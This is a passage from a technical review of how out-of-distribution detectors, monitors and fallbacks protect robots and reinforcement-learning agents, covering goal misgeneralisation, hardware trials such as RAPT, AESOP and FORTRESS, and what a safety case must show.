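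Ensemble disagreement can reveal failures that come from a lack of data, as it did before a collision in familiar traffic in the junction simulation, but not errors that all the networks share. Suppose one box in ten is too heavy for a light grip, and the arm cannot observe the weight. With enough data, the networks all agree that a light grip has a 90% chance of success. That is correct on average, but an arm using the light grip drops every heavy box. An alarm for randomness in outcomes, like the one in the 2021 lorry study, could register the 10% risk. But it could not identify the heavy boxes, so it would have to stop the arm for every box or none.

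### More varied training

Developers can prevent some goal misgeneralisation by training agents in situations where the possible goals call for different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze with cheese near one corner, and the agents kept relying on its usual location until the area in which it could appear was quite large.

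In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how many such levels an agent needs. They built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", required different behaviour. When levels were selected at random, agents needed about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. Rare levels have little influence on average reward. If they make up 1% of training, a policy that fails all of them loses at most 1% of the maximum reward.

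The team's alternative favours levels θ in which the current policy π has high regret, measured here in expected return V:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

If the cheese is in the corner, a policy that always goes there scores 1 out of a possible 1, so its regret is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere and the policy never finds it, the regret is 1. Training then concentrates on levels where regret is high, even if they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

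Real training only approximates this ideal. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when it differed from the proxy in 1% of levels. In the keys-and-chests game, the most flexible method did worse than random selection when it had to use the agent's past results to estimate the best possible return. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible return there.

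The proof also assumes that the training environment can produce the critical levels and reward the right behaviour in them. Developers who never thought of moving the coin might build a simulator in which its position is fixed.

### Checking the features behind a decision

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks the internal representation of a neural network used for landing aircraft. Engineers first identify the meaningful features that the network's prediction relies on. If those features are missing from the representation during a landing, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

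This approach suits cases in which the right features are missing, but the CoinRun agent relies on the wrong ones. If its decisions depend on walls and ledges, those will still be present when the coin moves, so the monitor would not detect a problem. The inspection before deployment could be more useful, because it might reveal that the agent does not use the coin as a feature. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of images with and without a coin is a simple test of this kind, but developers have to know which object to remove.

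### Predicting the failure

A monitor that predicts failure instead of novelty can have the same blind spot if it relies on the agent's own signals. SMARLA, for example, groups states by their Q-values. If those values don't depend on where the coin is, a level with a misplaced coin falls into the same groups as a normal one. Römer and colleagues' system might also miss an agent that confidently ignores the coin, because it measures novelty in the policy's internal representation.

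*ActProbe* (2026) detects failures from the robot's actions alone, because the policy's internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, which makes a detector harder to apply to new tasks. But a skilful run towards the wrong goal may produce the same actions as a skilful run towards the right one.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and for steady behaviour that makes no progress. Steady failures take longer to recognise, so in CoinRun the alarm might come only after the agent had passed the coin. Other monitors judge a robot's success using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Such a model doesn't depend on the agent's features, but someone still has to specify that the coin is the goal.

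### Asking a human which goal is right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had a human choose between two possible goals for an agent in *CoinRun*. The agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 new levels without reward. From these data, an algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A human could choose the correct one by comparing a picture of success under each goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new conditions, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

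The team tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Coin reached |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| New method, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| New method, after the human's choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement. They base this on how much each agent improved on random rightward moves, which was 16.2 percentage points for the new method and 3.6 for the standard agent. The new agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also trained in the new conditions, so the human's choice does not explain the whole difference. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

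This kind of review also requires the algorithm to propose the right goal and developers to notice that conditions have changed. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected future reward falls too low, and also at random times. The random handovers don't depend on the agent noticing a problem, so they can expose a confident agent to better behaviour, but they become less frequent over time. If the coin first moved late in the agent's lifetime, the next random handover could come long after the agent had run past the coin.

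## Trials on physical robots and experience with deployed systems

Unlike a simulated robot, a real one may break when it falls, so hardware trials are small, and researchers have good reason to end a run before any harm occurs. The small number of runs and the early stops both make it hard to measure how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### A humanoid robot outside the simulator

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train policies to walk at a set speed, perform two dances and throw. Friction, delays and sensor noise on the real robot all differ from those in the simulator.

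The detector, RAPT, is a neural network with memory that learns from normal simulated runs. Like an autoencoder, it reconstructs the latest reading from a compressed version of the recent ones, but with a mean and a variance for each measurement. (For walking, it predicts the reading from the previous one and the last action instead.) The score ℓ for each measurement is the negative log-likelihood of its real value. The alarm sounds if one measurement's score or the average of all the scores is too high:

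$$\ell_{t,i} > \tau_i + 5\sigma_i \ \text{ for some } i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar\ell_t > \tau + 3\sigma$$

Here τ is the highest score in a set of normal runs and σ is the standard deviation. Checking each measurement separately matters because a single faulty joint hardly changes the average.

The team set these limits using three one-minute runs on the real robot, which gave 9,000 time steps at 50 per second. If steps were independent, each measurement would exceed its highest score from those runs about three times in a normal ten-minute run. The added margin makes such false alarms much rarer.

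RAPT's alarms also depend on whether its limits were calibrated on simulated or real runs. With limits from simulated runs, it flags the gap between the simulator and the real robot. Calibrating on real runs makes any constant gap part of the normal range, so RAPT flags only new disturbances. A policy could then perform poorly because of the real robot's ordinary friction without setting off an alarm.

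The trial had 15 normal runs and 63 in which the team introduced a disturbance, such as a push, an extra load, a collision, a delay or a motor fault. RAPT ran live on the robot, and the team later tested the other detectors on recordings of the same runs. The last row adds a simple check that each reading stays within its usual range.

| Detector | Disturbed runs flagged (of 63) | Normal runs flagged (of 15) |
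|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |
| Autoencoder with memory | 18 | 2 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |

RAPT's lead is large, though the comparison may favour it somewhat. If RAPT's alarm ended a run, a slower detector never received the later readings that might have triggered its own alarm. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 15 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

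Many of the disturbed runs ended early for safety and were too short for another detector, PatchAD, which needs a longer stretch of readings. On the 27 runs that were long enough, RAPT with the range check caught 75% of the disturbances, compared with 89% on all runs. The short runs probably included the most violent disturbances, which are easier to detect.

Munn and colleagues show cases in which a RAPT alarm triggered a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement, all prepared in advance. But they count alarms rather than falls or broken parts, don't separate dangerous disturbances from harmless ones, and report no matching runs with these responses switched off. The trial is therefore good evidence of detection on a real robot running a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how many falls the alarms prevented.

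RAPT was also useful without a handover. While the team was setting up the robot, RAPT flagged wrist motors with badly tuned control settings, a fault developers can correct before the robot does any work.

### Earlier trials

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied the basic safeguard to a physical robot. An autoencoder detected when the robot's visual input was unlike the training data, and the robot then switched from its neural network to a safe, slower way of navigating. The network was a learned model of perception, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

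In familiar surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster than with the safe fallback behaviour alone. This measures the learned component's effect on speed, not the detector's effect on safety, but it does give developers a practical reason not to run the fallback all the time.

*GONet* (2018) used a visual detector as an automatic emergency stop. In demonstrations on a real robot, it prevented collisions and a fall down a flight of stairs.

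Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, took a different approach and ignored changes that don't affect performance. Their method first calculates a limit, C_max, on the policy's average cost in training conditions, which holds with high probability. It then compares this limit with the average cost of n attempts in new conditions, and declares a shift if

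$$\bar C_{\text{new}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - C_{\max} > 0$$

where δ′ is the share of the permitted false-alarm rate that covers bad luck in the new attempts. The team trained its policies by minimising the limit itself, which is neither standard reinforcement learning nor pure imitation.

Farid and colleagues tested a simulated drone on obstacle courses that looked different from those in training but were no harder. Two standard novelty detectors declared a shift in 100% and 98.6% of these tests, while one of the team's own methods did so in only 0.1%, avoiding nearly all needless alarms.

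A drawback is that the robot has to fail before the detector can respond. For a robot arm that learned to grasp mugs, each attempt is scored 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, and C_max is 0.1. With δ′ at 4%, the formula gives a positive result only if at least 6 of 10 attempts fail, or at least 23 of 100.

With a real robot arm, Farid and colleagues detected a shift after three attempts to grasp bowls instead of mugs. With ten mugs at each of five settings, they detected a shift only when the mugs' positions varied over the widest range, half a metre. In ten flights per setting with a real drone, their detectors detected a strong wind from a fan, although the drone's policy received only depth images, which do not show wind. The detectors did not reach the required 95% confidence when the gaps between obstacles were narrower.

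No fallback took over in these trials. The method cannot stop the first crash, but it suits decisions such as whether to keep using a robot in a new building, when a few failed attempts are tolerable.

### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

Two systems discussed in Hodge and colleagues' review are designed to distinguish harmless surprises from dangerous ones before a crash. They use foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text or images. These models can recognise that a burning roof is a bad place to land even if the robot has never encountered one. But a detailed answer may take several seconds, and a drone keeps moving in that time. Both systems control the robot by planning with a model of its motion, not with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

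*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that works in two stages. In the first, software turns the camera image into a short text listing the objects and their locations. A small language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP then compares this embedding with those of ordinary scenes, much as a nearest-neighbour detector compares states. This takes about 0.05 seconds on a drone's computer.

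If the scene is unusual, AESOP queries a larger language model, which either dismisses the anomaly or selects one of several prepared fallbacks. Meanwhile, the planner keeps every fallback possible. It requires the planned commands u for all fallbacks i and j to be identical for the next K time steps, the longest time the answer should take:

$$u^{(i)}_{t:t+K} = u^{(j)}_{t:t+K}$$

The drone can therefore start moving before it is clear which fallback it will need. In practice, this usually makes it slow down.

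Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the selected fallback region in time if the planner starts with a workable plan, its model of the drone's motion is correct, and the language model's answer arrives within K steps. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model selects the right fallback.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the selected region every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The comparison shows the value of planning for the delay, but it didn't include a drone without a safeguard, and it counted reaching the selected region as a success even if the selection was wrong.

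The hardware trial used a small quadrotor that had to land on a red box. Sinha and colleagues describe its behaviour in three kinds of scenario:

- With ordinary clutter on the ground, it landed on the red box as planned.
- With another drone on the red box, it landed on a blue box instead. With both boxes occupied, it flew to a holding zone.
- With an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down, the language model dismissed the anomaly, and it landed on the red box.

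A pure novelty detector gets cases like the keyboard scenario wrong. However, these are demonstrations, and the account of them is qualitative, with no rate of crashes or bad landings to compare with an unguarded drone's.

The choice of language model involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. In a separate test on written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback for 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 82% and 28%. On the drone's hardware, GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to answer and GPT-3.5 Turbo took three, so the team flew with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may offer a better balance, but the drone still has to plan for the slowest likely answer.

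The team set K at 4.3 seconds, because 95% of 500 trial queries took no longer than that. About one answer in 20 could therefore arrive too late for the guarantee, though none did during the flights. The motion model also left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the blue box.

A second stage can still greatly change the break-even condition. In the earlier example, where 80% of handovers were needless, the safeguard raised the rate of harm from 1% to 1.21%. If a language model dismissed 90% of the needless alarms but also 11% of the timely ones, the rate would fall to 0.56%. This assumes that GPT-4's results on written descriptions carry over to real scenes and that waiting for the answer causes no harm.

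That assumption is also doubtful for the first stage. On simulated driving images, AESOP's best text-based detector was about 94% accurate when given a correct list of objects, but at most 70% accurate with the list that the image software actually produced. A detector that relies on written descriptions cannot flag a hazard that the description leaves out.

### Preparing the fallback in advance

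Engineers have to define AESOP's fallback regions. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) partly remove this requirement with FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. FORTRESS relies on another monitor to raise the first alarm, then looks for a safe destination and a safe route to it.

FORTRESS does the slow work during normal operation. Engineers provide a general strategy such as landing on an empty flat roof, and a vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image. Another model lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". For each danger φ, FORTRESS measures how far the embedding of a scene, e, is from the embedding of the danger:

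$$D_\varphi(e) = 1 - \frac{e \cdot e_\varphi}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e_\varphi\rVert}$$

A location counts as unsafe if its distance is below a limit that nearly all safe scenes exceed. FORTRESS can therefore accept a person and a ladder separately but flag a person standing on a ladder, without any example of such an accident. Each danger has its own limit, so false alarms can add up. If ten limits each flagged 5% of safe scenes independently, together they would flag about 40%.

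The timings from the drone's hardware show why the early preparation matters:

| Task | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| Set the limits | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a location for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

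A drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers more than three metres while the planner runs. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't require the normal flight plan to preserve an escape route, so a late alarm could still leave the drone with no safe path.

In simulation, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, every roof had something dangerous on it. An adapted version of AESOP planned paths close to people and fire engines, because its planner avoided physical obstacles but not other dangers. Another system kept four metres away from every object and often found no path. All three tests begin after the alarm, so they test only the fallback.

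The real drone had to choose which of five model buildings to land on. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, and one had two vehicles on top. The drone landed on a roof garden, one of the two relatively safe choices. This single demonstration shows that the components can work together, but it doesn't establish how often they would fail.

Ganai and colleagues also collected data with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They used these data only to test whether FORTRESS could recognise dangerous scenes, and compared it with asking a reasoning model directly:

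| Method | Dangerous scenes flagged | Safe scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% |

With the best embeddings, FORTRESS had the highest average of the two rates, but it missed 18% of the dangers, more than either reasoning model in the table. Qwen2 had the lowest average of the three embedding models in synthetic tests for boats and cars, so a developer who chose embeddings from those tests would have picked a model that did worse than Qwen2 on this robot.

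### How large would a proper trial have to be?

A closed-loop test on hardware would expose a robot to the same disturbances with the safeguard on and with it off, in random order. None of the trials above reports such a comparison.

Suppose a robot falls in 50% of disturbed runs without a safeguard and 25% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 runs in each group. If the safeguard instead reduced falls from 10% to 5%, they would need about 435 per group. If the team behind the humanoid trial had split its 63 disturbed runs into two groups, they could have detected only a very large effect.

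Runs without the detector are the most likely to damage the robot. Researchers could reduce the damage with a safety harness or padding and count the falls that would have happened. They would also need runs in which nothing disturbs the robot, to count any harm from false alarms.

### Commercial systems

Commercial systems operate for far longer than any laboratory trial, but operators' accounts of them describe mixtures of learned components, planning and fixed rules, not pure reinforcement-learning policies. These accounts also lack a comparison group.

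In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that controls cooling in data centres. Every few minutes, neural networks predict the effects of possible actions. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and local controls check the chosen action against safety limits. If necessary, control returns to the rules that ran the cooling before.

Such a site is almost ideal for this kind of safeguard. Temperatures change slowly and the ordinary rules already work, so the fallback nearly always succeeds, and a needless handover does almost no harm beyond wasting energy. Even a poor detector could meet the break-even condition here, so a good safety record would be weak evidence that the detector works well.

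Driverless taxis have a harder problem, because a stopped car can be a hazard. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars reportedly stalled in the streets. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge of these requests.

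An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes ten requests a minute, and the staff can keep up. During a power cut, each moving car asks every six minutes. If B cars are waiting for an answer, their number changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{600 - B}{6} - 20$$

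cars per minute. After five minutes, about 270 cars are standing still, and a new request has to wait almost 14 minutes. If the power cut lasts, the number levels off at 480, four fifths of the fleet.

The cars share the same software, city and remote staff, so a single event can set off hundreds of alarms at once. The fallback then works less often, and each handover causes more harm because stopped cars block other traffic and possibly fire engines. Tests on one car at a time would miss this, even if they correctly found that remote staff answer within seconds and that one stopped car causes little harm.

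A fleet operator therefore has to test the fallback at city scale. It could also give cars a second fallback that doesn't need a human response, such as pulling over, or send every car the same confirmed information about a power cut.

The San Francisco case doesn't show that the cars should have driven on when their uncertainty was high, because there is no comparison with the same evening without the requests. Without them, some cars would probably have crossed the dark junctions safely and others might have crashed.

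### What a safety case has to show

Engineers in safety-critical industries usually justify a system with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence connected by a structured chain of arguments. The safety case starts with hazards for the whole system and derives requirements for each component. Testers independent of the developers then check those requirements. The safety case must be approved before deployment, and the operator must keep it up to date while the system is in use.

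Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization are particularly relevant to cars. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers are expected to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety requirements, training data, testing and checks during operation for AI components in road vehicles. A detector can help manufacturers meet these requirements, but a high AUROC is not enough on its own.

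A safety case that relies on OOD detection has to support three claims.

Developers cannot list every unusual event, but they can identify the kinds of change that could cause harm and explain why their tests represent them. For a humanoid robot, these would include pushes, loads and motor faults. Developers must also show that the changes they chose suit the place where the robot will be used. If they tested it on dry laboratory floors, they need further evidence before it works in a wet kitchen.

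To show that the detector finds faults in time, the safety case needs a detection rate for each kind of fault, because the mix of faults in a trial may differ from the mix in use. RAPT with the range check missed 7 of 63 disturbed runs. Suppose all seven misses were among ten runs with one kind of fault, and that this kind made up half of all faults in use. The detection rate in use would then be 65%, not the 89% measured in the trial. The safety case also needs the detection delay for each kind of fault, to show that the state is still recoverable when the alarm sounds.

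**Detection and fallback together lower the rate of harm.** Suppose a detector catches 89% of dangerous events, three quarters of its alarms come in time, and the fallback succeeds 90% of the time after a timely alarm. The safeguard then prevents about 60% of the harm, minus any harm caused by needless handovers. Multiplying separate results gives only a rough estimate, because the events that are hardest to detect may also be the hardest to recover from. A closed-loop test avoids this problem because it measures detection and fallback together.

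To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 representative runs without any harm. That many runs are easier to do in simulation than on hardware, but then the safety case must also show that the simulator reproduces the relevant dangers.

Evidence that a detector works may no longer hold after developers retrain the robot's policy. Retraining can change the robot's normal movements, and a detector fitted to the old ones may raise needless alarms or miss new faults. Hodge and colleagues therefore include a plan for updates and alerts in the development process. The plan covers what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess the alert's impact and how they correct the cause.
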